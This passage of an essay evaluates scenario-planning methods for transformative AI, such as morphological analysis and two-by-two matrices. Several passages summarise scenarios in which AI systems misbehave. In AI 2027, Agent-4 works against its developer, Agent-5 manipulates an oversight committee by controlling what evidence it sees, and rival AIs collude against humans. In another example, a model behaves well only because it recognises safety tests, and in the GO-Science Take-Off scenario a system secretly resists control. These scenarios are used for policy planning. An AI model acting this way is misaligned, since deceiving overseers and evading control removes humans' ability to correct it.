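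Another approach is to draw a causal map. In *Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, Clarke and colleagues linked 26 parameters to the probability of an existential catastrophe, so an analyst can represent a policy as a change to one parameter and follow its effects. Katzke considers this approach fragile because it depends on getting a complicated diagram right for unprecedented events.

### How morphological analysis works

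*Morphological analysis* allows planners to keep many dimensions without examining every combination. It has a close relationship to the two-by-two matrix, since, as Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, points out, a typology with two dimensions is itself a small morphological model. When planners use the method for scenarios, they usually take four steps:

1. List the dimensions and give each a few possible values.
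2. Compare each value with every value of the other dimensions, and judge whether the two could exist together.
3. Discard every combination that contains at least one inconsistent pair.
4. Sort the remaining combinations into a few groups, and write a story for each.

Suppose a group has three dimensions. AI progress can stall, continue or take off; there can be one leading developer or several; and the leading models can be open or closed. There are 12 combinations but 16 pairs to judge, so with this few dimensions, judging pairs is more work than judging each combination directly. The group decides that others would catch up with a single leader if progress stalled, which removes two combinations. It also decides that a single leader couldn't stay ahead if it gave its best models away, which removes two more and leaves eight.

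The method becomes worthwhile as the number of dimensions grows. If *V* is the total number of values and *vᵢ* the number in dimension *i*, the number of pairs to judge is (*V*² − Σ*vᵢ*²)/2. The first term counts every pairing of two values, the second removes pairings within the same dimension, and dividing by two corrects for counting each pair twice. For a two-by-two matrix, the formula gives four pairs, which are the four cells.

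In *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, Ritchey (2015) compares how quickly the number of combinations and the number of pairs of values grow as dimensions are added. Five dimensions with four values each have 1,024 combinations and 160 pairs. Nine such dimensions have 262,144 combinations but only 576 pairs. A single inconsistent pair removes a large share of the combinations because it rules out every one that contains it. Ritchey says that ruling out inconsistent pairs typically removes 90% or even 99% of the combinations.

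The judgements in step 2 can rest on different grounds. Some pairs contradict each other by definition. In a study of Sweden's bomb shelters, for example, giving everyone shelters of the same quality contradicted giving priority only to the largest cities. Other pairs conflict with what people know about the world, as with a strategy of preventing earthquakes. Judgements can also be normative, when a group rejects a combination because it thinks things ought not to be that way. Ritchey warns that planners should use normative judgements with care and label them clearly.

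Planners can also rule out too many combinations, so Ritchey insists on asking whether two values conflict *directly*. If they conflict only through a third factor, rejecting the pair may remove combinations that are possible when that factor is different. Checking pairs also can't identify three values that are compatible two at a time but impossible together.

With suitable software, a planner can skip step 4 and instead fix one value, such as a single leading developer, to see which values of the other dimensions remain possible. This is probably the method's greatest advantage over a matrix, but planners lose it once they reduce the results to a few stories.

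### From 15 million combinations to four scenarios

*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) uses a variation of this method with 14 dimensions, including the speed of takeoff, the time until advanced AI, who develops it and where, the strength of international governance, and the main technical danger. Four dimensions have four values each and ten have three, so there are 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations. Ruling out one pair of values from two of the three-value dimensions would remove a ninth of these, or about 1.7 million.

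There are 46 values in total. (The paper's text gives 47, but its table of results and its definitions list 46, which fits the number of combinations.) The sum of the squares is 4 × 16 + 10 × 9 = 154, so the number of pairs to judge is (2,116 − 154)/2 = 981. At one minute per pair, a group would need more than 16 hours.

Kilian and colleagues asked much less of their experts, who only had to rate each value separately, once for its likelihood and once for its impact on society and security. The survey went to AI companies, universities, risk analysts, and people active in forums and conferences on AI risk. The researchers received 79 sets of likelihood ratings and 42 sets of impact ratings. Impact seems to have been harder to rate because it required more speculation.

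The team then scored each pair of values by averaging their ratings. For example, human-level AGI had a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive, moderately fast takeoff had 0.55, so the pair scored 0.53. This is a serious weakness, because the average doesn't reflect whether the two values are compatible. International cooperation on AI had a likelihood of 0.37, strong international governance had 0.43, and weak governance had 0.44. Cooperation therefore scores slightly higher with weak governance (0.405) than with strong governance (0.40), even though cooperation with weak governance looks close to a contradiction.

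A consistency check is supposed to catch such cases, but the paper's only example of an inconsistent pair is a value paired with itself. The final model has 1,120 pairs, but 46 values can form only 1,035 different pairs, even including pairs within the same dimension. The team may have counted some pairs in both directions.

Next, the team used *k-means*, an algorithm that sorts data points into a preset number of groups so that each point is close to the centre of its own group. The team chose four groups, then matched the values to them and wrote a narrative for each.

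| Scenario | How AI develops | When advanced AI arrives | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Slowly, while countries turn inward | After about 2062 | Misuse, especially cyberattacks |
| Accelerating Change | Fairly fast, led by powerful Western companies | About 2042 to 2062 | Institutions can't keep up |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | Unexpectedly, from many interacting AI agents | About 2042 to 2062 | Networks of agents pursue the wrong goals |
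| Emergence | Very fast, in one centralised programme outside the West | Before 2042 | AI systems seek power |

The third scenario is the best argument for the method. Many planners would draw an axis from slow to fast takeoff, but few would think of general intelligence emerging from communication between many limited systems. But the idea came from existing work by the researcher Eric Drexler rather than from the clustering, and the team had already included it as one of its 46 values.

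Otherwise, the four scenarios mostly run along a single line from low impact to high impact. The team's own network analysis similarly suggests that the fourteen dimensions largely reduce to one. It divided their values into two communities, one leaning towards slow takeoffs and widely distributed AI, and the other towards fast takeoffs and centralised AI.

The scenarios also depend heavily on what experts believed in 2022, and adding dimensions does not correct an error that most of the experts share. Respondents thought advanced AI was most likely to arrive in 20 to 40 years, and three of the four scenarios put it after 2042. By late 2026, many people who follow AI closely expected it far sooner.

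Researchers might learn more from the same experts by asking conditional questions, such as how likely a fast takeoff is if AGI comes within ten years, and how likely it is if AGI takes forty. Experts who disagree about when AGI will arrive may still agree about what would follow if it arrived soon. But 14 dimensions make 91 pairs to ask about, each with at least nine combinations of values, and experts' answers about AI can change with the wording of the question.

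### How the Centre for Future Generations reached ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations treated each of its nine parameters as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 combinations and 144 pairs of values. Its team worked through pairs and triplets, and discarded combinations that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. It published four of its rules:

- If AI doesn't automate AI research, the team ignored worlds in which alignment remains unsolved, because less capable systems make this less dangerous.
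- If AI doesn't automate AI research, there is no all-out race between the United States and China.
- Without an international agreement, one developer can't be a year ahead of everyone while the United States has only a narrow lead over China.
- If powerful open models exist, people misuse them on a large scale.

These four rules alone would reduce the 512 combinations to 210. The Centre for Future Generations then sorted the remaining combinations into about ten groups, judging which differences would matter to a policymaker.

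Some of the rules are debatable. For example, governments might start a race well before AI automates research, because they expect that it will. The third rule illustrates a conflict that appears only when three values are combined, but it may exclude too much. The parameter for a narrow lead requires the leading American developer to be less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. Read literally, this also holds if a Chinese developer is a year ahead of everybody, so the rule excludes that world too.

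The fourth rule leaves out worlds in which powerful open models do little harm. The team acknowledged that such worlds are possible, but excluded them because misuse matters more to policymakers and the team wanted fewer scenarios. Testing a ban on open models against the remaining worlds will therefore make the ban look better than it should, because the worlds in which it would be unnecessary are missing.

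Twenty experts from academia, civil society and government then commented on drafts, and their feedback changed the stories considerably. The team had assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, but some experts thought rival powers might instead settle into a long, tense stand-off, so the team gave the scenario both endings. After Chinese developers released strong open models, the team also revised an ending of its Take-off scenario to allow for AI development spread across more countries.

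Özcan and colleagues published the results in July 2025 as five scenarios with two endings each. Besides the Plateau and Big AI, the scenarios are Diplomacy (in which a major AI incident slows the training of larger models), Arms Race and Take-off. Each pair of endings shares the same early years and separates at a particular event, so a reader can see what the difference depends on. A matrix has no such branching point, because its four stories can diverge from the first day for any number of reasons.

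The Centre for Future Generations' web page *The future of AI* introduces its scenarios as "based on two key variables", speed and concentration, which are the axes of its map, though it adds that the underlying framework includes more factors. The two axes leave out the greatest difference between the Diplomacy and Arms Race scenarios, which is how governments respond. In the think tank's projections, the computing power used for the largest training run initially grows by a factor of 3.25 a year in both scenarios, and progress in automating AI research is the same in both until 2027.

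### How the Government Office for Science chose five

The British government's scenarios are easier to check because the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) scores each one from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty. The office wrote this first set in 2023 for the AI Safety Summit that November. It gave each of the five uncertainties two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. According to the office, checking the outcomes against each other cut these to 13, and experts then voted for the five that seemed the most diverse and informative. More than 70 experts contributed to the project.

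| Uncertainty | Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI "Wild West" | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | AI Disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Access | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Global cooperation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

In the first scenario, someone releases very capable but unpredictable open models, and misuse and accidents follow. In the second, companies use capable but narrow systems to automate jobs. The third has many moderately capable systems, including tools made for criminals. In the fourth, a very general system spreads through the economy, and testing it in all its uses may be impossible. In the fifth, progress is slower than investors hoped.

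In this set, both scenarios with open access score 1 or 2 for safety, and all three with restricted access score 4 or 5. None has a few companies in control of a clearly unsafe system. Either the consistency check or the vote must have removed that possibility, but GO-Science included it in the 2026 update. Its Take-Off scenario scores 2 for distribution and 1 for security. In that scenario, a small partnership of American companies and the US government controls the most advanced system, which secretly resists human control.

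Starting with 32 combinations doesn't prevent the people choosing among them from favouring a certain mood. The Government Office for Science deliberately left out any largely favourable scenario so that policymakers would have problems to solve. To balance risks and opportunities better, its 2026 set added Augmented Growth, in which AI mostly helps workers and international standards keep systems fairly secure.

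### Whether two axes would have been enough

The scores make it possible to test whether two axes could have produced the same set. If a capability of 4 or 5 counts as high, crossing capability with access puts the 2023 scenarios here:

| | Restricted access | Open access |
|---|---|---|
| High capability | AI Disrupts the Workforce; Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Unpredictable Advanced AI |
| Lower capability | AI Disappoints | AI "Wild West" |

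Three of the four cells hold one scenario each, and the fourth holds two. A group that had started with these axes could have written four of the five scenarios, but it would have had to choose between automation by narrow systems and dependence on a very general one. The scenario about dependence would have been a bad one to leave out for a summit on AI safety.

This test favours the matrix too much, because it lets planners choose the axes after they have seen the scenarios. If they can also choose where to divide each scale, nine of the ten possible pairs of axes put at least one of these scenarios in every cell. The exception is access and safety, which are too closely linked. Almost any pair can therefore organise the scenarios afterwards, but that doesn't show that a group starting from the same pair would have thought of them. A group given "high capability, restricted access", for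 example, could have written many stories other than these two.

For the 2026 set, a slightly larger grid is enough. GO-Science groups the scenarios by whether AI progress slows, continues or takes off. Crossing this with global cooperation separates all five:

| | Cooperation scores 3 or more | Cooperation scores 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress slows | Slow Burn | Open Frontier |
| Progress continues | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy |
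| Progress takes off | (no scenario) | Take-Off |

The empty cell is a world in which AI takes off while governments cooperate. A foreign ministry would probably want to know whether cooperation could still make that world safe or would come too late. The world may be unlikely, but the grid makes its absence obvious. A reader with only the five stories, each with six scores, would have trouble noticing the gap.

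However, the grid loses most of what makes the stories useful. Between Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, the labour displacement score rises from 2 to 4 and the distribution score falls from 3 to 1. In the first, several American companies develop the leading systems and overall unemployment stays stable. In the second, two American companies hold nearly the whole market and unemployment reaches recession levels. Weak cooperation doesn't explain all of these differences. A labour ministry can tell the two worlds apart without the extra dimensions, but it needs them to understand why the worlds differ.

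All three projects gave their readers four or five main scenarios, about as many as a matrix. People can't read 210 stories, or remember them well enough to test a policy against each. (Robust decision making uses computer searches that can handle far more, but only with a model of how the plan works.) So most of the benefit of the extra dimensions comes before anyone starts writing the scenarios, when a group sees combinations it would otherwise have overlooked and has to give reasons for discarding them.

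This benefit was large for the Centre for Future Generations, whose rules outsiders can read and dispute. It was much smaller for Kilian and colleagues, because averaging separate ratings removed the information about combinations that the method is meant to provide. The method also takes considerable money and time. The centre's project lasted eight months, and the first British set, written for a summit in 2023, came out in April 2025, by which time parts of it were out of date.

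A planning group with a few days can get some of the benefit of extra dimensions with much less work. It can draw an ordinary matrix, write the four stories, and then score each story on the five or six uncertainties that didn't become axes. In the World Economic Forum's matrix for jobs, for example, a score for market concentration would have revealed the unintended difference between the two worlds with fast AI progress.

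## Whether fixed axes can describe a transformed world

Extra dimensions let a group describe more worlds, but each dimension is still a scale that people choose today. If AI changes society as much as the industrial revolution did, those scales may not describe the result well. For example, a planner in 1750 could have used harvest quality and the price of horses as axes, and none of the four scenarios would have resembled Manchester a century later.

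Whether this makes matrices useless for transformative AI depends on what goes wrong. The poles might be too close together, AI might change what the other axis measures, the world might pass through several cells, or an axis might stop mattering.

### Poles that turn out too mild

A group sets the poles of each axis by asking what could plausibly happen, and Derbyshire and colleagues found that people interpret "plausible" much like "probable". If people also underestimate AI, even their extreme pole may be less extreme than what happens.

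There is now good evidence that fixed axes can describe a transformed world. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with the results.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
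| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effects yet | No large effects yet |

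Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most. Experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

Most of these forecasts are central guesses, and a pole is supposed to be more extreme, but some of the misses were large enough that a pole could have been wrong too. Todd was more bullish than most, so a group could easily have put its fast pole for FrontierMath near his 32%. On the Millennium problems, he gave AI a 7% chance of success by December 2027. An outcome that unlikely is a good candidate for a pole, so a group that had asked him for an extreme instead of a best guess might have got the right answer.

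Forecasters who specialise in fast scenarios have been surprised too. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead slightly shortened their timelines and became somewhat more confident in them (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Three months later METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large below 4%. But METR would not be surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, so the model may have been less wrong than it looks.

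One very fast scenario held up better. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) described a path from unreliable AI agents in mid-2025 to superintelligence at the end of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. For example, the scenario predicted a score of 85% on a coding test by mid-2025, when the best real score was 74.5%. A group that had used *AI 2027* as its fast pole would have seen events stay between its poles for more than a year. But if METR is right, AI's contribution to research is now five months ahead of the scenario.

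The last row of Todd's comparison shows that the error isn't the same on every axis, so planners would be mistaken to stretch every axis by the same amount. In early 2025, a labour ministry would probably have set its pole for AI capability too low and its pole for unemployment by late 2026 about right, or even too high.

Todd attributes part of his error to arithmetic. He hadn't fully appreciated that, when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Suppose the longest task AI can do went from one hour to three in a year. Adding two hours each year gives seven hours after two more years, while tripling each year gives 27. A group should at least work out both figures before deciding what counts as extreme.

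Poles for AI also go out of date quickly. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that companies would rather keep than their human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first three months of 2026. If a group had chosen 2028 as its "short timelines" pole in January, that year would have been one well-known forecaster's median by April. By November, he and five co-authors all thought that a more advanced milestone, an AI that could replace the best human AI researchers, would probably arrive in 2027.

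This record is a good reason to distrust the poles that groups choose for AI capability. Groups can still use the matrix, because they can move a pole in five minutes, but it is hard to know how far to move it.

### Reasoning backwards from an extreme

Wright and Goodwin's backwards logic method deals with this difficulty by starting at the extreme. Wright and colleagues call ordinary forward reasoning "downhill thinking", because it is easier to go from causes to effects. An invented national AI safety institute could apply the method's four steps like this:

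1. Identify the organisation's objectives. One of the institute's objectives is to test every powerful model before it can do serious harm.
2. Imagine extreme but still plausible success and failure for each objective. An extreme failure would be a whole year in which the institute tests none of the leading models in time.
3. List the factors that could cause each extreme, and trace the chain of causes. Companies might gain more from using their best models for research than from selling them, and so stop releasing them. If the institute's agreements cover only models that are about to go on sale, no company would have to show it anything.
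4. Ask whether the outcome could plausibly be even more extreme. The institute might test a dangerous model and declare it safe, because the model recognised the tests and behaved well during them. The group then repeats step 3 for this worse failure. If it can't think of anything worse, it writes down why.

In *AI 2027*, the UK's institute experiences a failure much like the one in step 3. The leading company has promised to share its models with the institute before deployment, but it defines deployment as public release and keeps its best models to itself.

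The example also provides a possible axis, which is whether developers release their best models or keep them for their own use. A group that only extended the trend in test scores would be unlikely to think of it, because test scores measure how good a model is, not what companies do with it.

Step 4 is useful even when a group gets it wrong, because the group has to state its reasons. Todd thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. If a group had written that down as its reason for excluding major mathematical discoveries, it would have known which pole to reconsider as soon as AI started solving open problems.

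But step 2 still requires plausible outcomes, and a group can only judge plausibility from what it already believes. Researchers who expected a famous open problem to be solved in about 2054 might well have rejected 2026 as absurd. Moving the poles apart also leaves more of the outcomes people expect between them, so a group that moves them far may need a middle value, as in Katzke's grid.

### When AI changes the other axis

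A more serious objection is that very capable AI could change how the factor on the second axis works. Planners who cross AI progress with another factor assume that this factor could turn out either way but would mean the same thing regardless of AI progress. If AI changed how the factor works, the contents of a cell would change while its label stayed the same. This is a bigger problem than a link between the axes, which only makes some cells more likely than others.

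A foreign ministry might build a matrix whose axes are the speed of AI progress and the strength of international coordination. Today, strong coordination would mean that governments negotiate limits on AI, check that others respect them, and resist the temptation to race ahead. Capable AI might affect all three.

| Activity | With today's AI | With far more capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Diplomats exchange offers over months | AI advisers assess offers within hours, and might make deals of their own |
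| Verifying | Inspectors count chips and watch large data centres | AI could search far more evidence, but better methods might let secret projects use fewer chips |
| Competing | A six-month lead wins customers and prestige | A six-month lead might decide a war |

The changes don't all favour the same pole. In *AI 2027*, faster AI makes one government want coordination more and the other less. The country that is behind becomes desperate for a treaty because it fears its rival's AI could overthrow its government. It offers large concessions in November 2027, but the American president refuses because the United States is winning.

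Verification could change even more. In the same scenario, Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that two countries could jointly design a superintelligence that is bound to obey their treaty, then gradually replace their own systems with it. If one country cheated when the replacement was 30% complete, it would have to fight 30% of its own infrastructure as well as its rival's, so neither would need to trust the other much. This is only an idea, because it depends on solving alignment for superintelligence, which nobody has done. Still, an axis based on today's diplomacy might have little in common with the coordination that is possible later.

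The parties that coordinate could change as well. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AI systems agree in 2028 to support each other's interests against humans, while the two governments arm against each other. A planner couldn't place this world at either end of a coordination axis, because coordination is weak between the governments but strong between the AI systems.

The influence also runs from coordination to AI. In July 2026 the same team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to ban runaway improvement of AI by AI, with checks on both sides. Rodriguez and Cox explain that superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade spent on alignment and on spreading the technology's power widely. Thomas Larsen, a team member, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development could take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed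 to just a single year". In this scenario, coordination determines how fast AI develops, and AI then changes what the next agreement can include.

Timing matters, and a plain matrix doesn't record it. Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024) illustrate this in *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society* with a thought experiment about the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard developed the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in the mid-1930s, chemists in Germany discovered fission in December 1938, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945, when the Second World War was nearly over. The Cold War followed. They ask what would have happened if the same discoveries had come in the early 1930s, during the Depression, as Hitler took power and Japan expanded in Asia. Countries might have used the bombs early, or fear of them might have prevented a war.

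One proposal is to write two sets of scenarios separately, one about how AI develops and one about the society around it, and then "inject" the AI scenarios into the social ones over periods of up to five years, five to fifteen years, and longer. Suppose a foreign ministry's scenario has bad relations until a crisis in 2030 leads to a treaty in 2032. Very capable AI injected in 2028 would arrive in a world of rivals, but in 2034 it would arrive under a treaty. If the rivals survive, both stories end with fast AI and strong coordination, so the matrix would place them in the same cell.

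The thought experiment is limited evidence because nobody can check what would have happened in the 1930s. The method also doesn't fully avoid the problem. Virmajoki and Laakkonen want the influence to run both ways, but a planner who introduces AI into a scenario in 2028 still has to rewrite everything in it after that year. Their worked example, about AI tools that find connections between research fields, ends in an ordinary two-by-two table that crosses whether such tools are present with whether universities encourage work across disciplines.

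The best defence of the matrix is to make the second axis a starting condition with a date. The ministry could define the poles by whether, at the end of 2027, the United States and China have an agreement that allows inspections of data centres. The scenario stories would then cover AI's later effects on bargaining, verification and competition. This answers the objection, but the ministry can no longer claim that its four cells describe how coordination ends up. The objection still holds if the axis represents the final state of the world in 2040.

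### Tracing *AI 2027* across a matrix

The world can also pass through several cells during a long transformation. A planner who names only the final cell leaves out the order of events and how much time there is to act.

*AI 2027* is a good test of fixed axes because its story has dates and numbers. Its main company is a fictional American developer called OpenBrain. One suitable axis is the *research speed-up*, or how many times faster OpenBrain improves its algorithms than it could without AI. A speed-up below ten counts as slow here, and ten or more as fast. The other axis is whether OpenBrain alone decides how to use its best model or shares that decision with the government.

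| Date in the story | Research speed-up | Who decides | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 times | The company | Slow, company |
| March 2027 | 4 times | The company | Slow, company |
| June 2027 | 10 times | The company | **Fast, company** |
| September 2027 | 50 times | The company | Fast, company |
| October 2027 | Above 10 times | A joint committee | **Fast, joint** |
| December 2027 | Above 10 times | The committee, in name only | No cell fits |

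The world first changes cells in June 2027, when OpenBrain makes about a year's progress every month. It changes again in October, when the White House puts officials on an oversight committee after a whistleblower tells the *New York Times* that OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, may be working against the company. By then OpenBrain has been making about a year's progress every week. The story starts in mid-2025, so the world spends about two years in the first cell and only four months in the second, when the government most needs a plan.

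The scenario then splits into two endings within a single cell. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Its successor, Agent-5, soon becomes so good at office politics that the committee sees only the evidence Agent-5 wants it to see. The company and the government still formally decide together, but neither is really in control. In the other ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, as summarized in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), and people remain in charge. Both endings start from "fast, joint", so a government that aimed only to reach that cell would not know whether it had succeeded.

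The path also depends on speed. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster. At a fifth of the pace, the five months from January to June would take 25 months, and the tenfold speed-up would come around February 2029. The government might well set up its committee before then. If it did, the world would pass through the fourth cell, "slow, joint", and enter the fast period with officials who had already learned the job.

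A matrix can still be useful when stories move between cells. In the standard method, all four stories begin in the present and end in different cells, so at least three must change cell. A group can draw each story as a path and date each crossing to record changes that a single label would omit. It can also test its options at each point on the path. For example, it might ask whether it could recruit a competent oversight committee within four months, and conclude that it should start earlier.

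The objection does hold against tests that use only the final state, such as the usual workshop table that scores each option in each world. In *AI 2027*, a policy of adding government representatives to the company's management might score well in the "fast, joint" quadrant and still come too late. Drawing a path across the matrix also doesn't solve the problem of December 2027, when the world no longer fits anywhere in the matrix.

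### When an axis no longer measures anything

The World Economic Forum's axis of workforce readiness could fail in a similar way. In the labour ministry's fifth world, where machines do nearly all paid work, well-trained and badly trained people are in much the same position. The matrix's two columns then no longer differ in any way that matters to the ministry, and moving the poles further apart wouldn't help.

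*AI 2027* describes a world that fits neither of the Forum's fast-AI scenarios. By mid-2028 people are losing their jobs, but Agent-5 manages the change so well, and governments share the new wealth so generously, that workers are happy to be replaced. They don't need the new skills that Supercharged Progress requires, and they aren't desperate, as people are in the Age of Displacement. A ministry that watched incomes and public contentment would think everything was going well. But in the story, humans have already lost control of their future by then, and neither of the Forum's axes covers that.

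A group can check for this problem before it draws the matrix by imagining the most extreme outcome on one axis and asking whether the other axis would still make a difference to its focal question. If it wouldn't, the second axis is useful only up to some point on the first, and the group should write down where that point is.

Often the group can choose an axis closer to what people care about. "Whether most people have a secure income" would cover wages, state benefits and a share of the profits from machines, so it would still apply after most jobs had disappeared. Frase's two axes, which he chose for a world without human labour, still apply for the same reason. Even these axes might stop being useful if AI systems took control and human ownership no longer mattered.

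Some futurists object more broadly that a matrix leaves a group's current ideology and worldview largely unexamined. They also object that the method is fundamentally binary, since it tries to derive four distinct futures from two drivers. A workforce readiness axis shows both faults. It rests on the assumptions that people get their income from jobs and that workers are the ones who have to adapt. All four worlds share these assumptions, so comparing the worlds won't reveal them. And because the axis runs only from limited to widespread readiness, it can't represent a world where readiness is irrelevant.

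The names of the worlds can also reflect an unstated point of view. Virmajoki and Laakkonen argue that the same advance in AI may look like growth to a technologist and like collapse to somebody watching the labour market. "Supercharged Progress", a world where most wages plummet, may be a fair name only from a company's point of view.

The critics would instead build scenarios from the bottom up. Participants map developments over time, work out their consequences, and look for feedback loops that speed up or slow change. This deals with the binary fault, because nobody has to fit the stories into four boxes. It would also suit the example of AI and coordination, which affect each other. It is less clear that it would reveal hidden assumptions, because people who take paid work for granted will probably still do so when they map a timeline.

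A group with a matrix can instead add a step to challenge its assumptions. In the *critical scenario method*, which Wright and colleagues recommend, participants ask who gains and who loses in each finished story, what power structures make this possible, whether the outcome is desirable, and what anyone should do about it. If the group asks who gains from workforce readiness, it will soon consider employers and the owners of the AI. It might then replace readiness with an axis for who receives the income that machines produce.

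Axes that measure how well people fit into present institutions, such as jobs or alliances, are the most likely to lose their meaning in a transformed world. Axes that measure what people need or who has power should stay meaningful for longer. A group can't be sure that any axis will stay meaningful, though, because it would have to know what the transformed world is like, and it built the matrix to explore that question.

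### Choices made before the transformation

The strongest defence of the matrix is that it could help people make choices before the transformation, even if nobody can describe the world afterwards. People have to make many important choices by then, such as whether to sign a treaty, train inspectors or let a company keep its best models secret. The effects of those choices depend at first on conditions that people already understand, such as how fast AI is improving, who is building it and whether governments are talking to each other, and the matrix can use these conditions as its axes.

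Other methods also struggle to describe the world after AI transforms it. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that predicting the strategy of AI systems that are better than people in most domains is like predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. They wrote down specific guesses anyway because doing so forced them to think through the details.

An obvious objection is that people make these choices for the sake of what follows, so they can't judge them without knowing it. A little algebra shows when they can. Suppose a government is deciding whether to build an inspection system for data centres. Let *a* be the chance that people will still be able to halt AI development when the transformation begins if the government builds the system, and *b* the chance if it doesn't. Let *V* be the value of the future if they can still halt it, and *W* the value if they can't. If the system affects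 the future only through this ability, then, before costs, it is worth

(*a* − *b*) × (*V* − *W*).

Nobody knows *V* or *W*. But if the ability to halt development is worth having in any future, *V* is greater than *W*, and the system helps whenever *a* is greater than *b*. The government can use a matrix to estimate *a* and *b* in each cell, because both depend on the world before the transformation. It might find that inspections raise the chance from 40% to 60% if AI progresses slowly, but barely raise it if progress is so fast that the inspectors arrive too late.

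The defence fails where people can't agree which situation is better to be in when the transformation begins. Suppose the government is considering helping one company gain a two-year lead. The lead could be very good if the company used it to make AI safe, and terrible if it used it to seize power. The choice depends on how the company would behave with powers that nobody has ever had, and a matrix of present conditions is little help in predicting that. Even for the inspection system, the algebra shows only whether the system helps. To decide how much to spend on it, the government would still need some idea of how much better *V* is than *W*.

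The choice also has to take effect before the axes stop being meaningful. Lifland and colleagues now give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If it does, a labour ministry that begins a four-month scenario project this winter will finish at most about nine months before that AI arrives. The ministry could still use the results to decide how to get money quickly to people who lose their jobs, but it shouldn't use them to choose between two-year training courses, because the readiness axis might no longer mean anything by the time the first students graduate.

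A planner who accepts this defence should end the stories at an event, such as the day when a company could replace all its human AI researchers with AI. The usual endpoint is a year, such as 2030, which might fall before the transformation or well after it. Each of the four stories would describe which treaties were in force by the time of the event, who could shut the systems down, and how people without work were getting an income.
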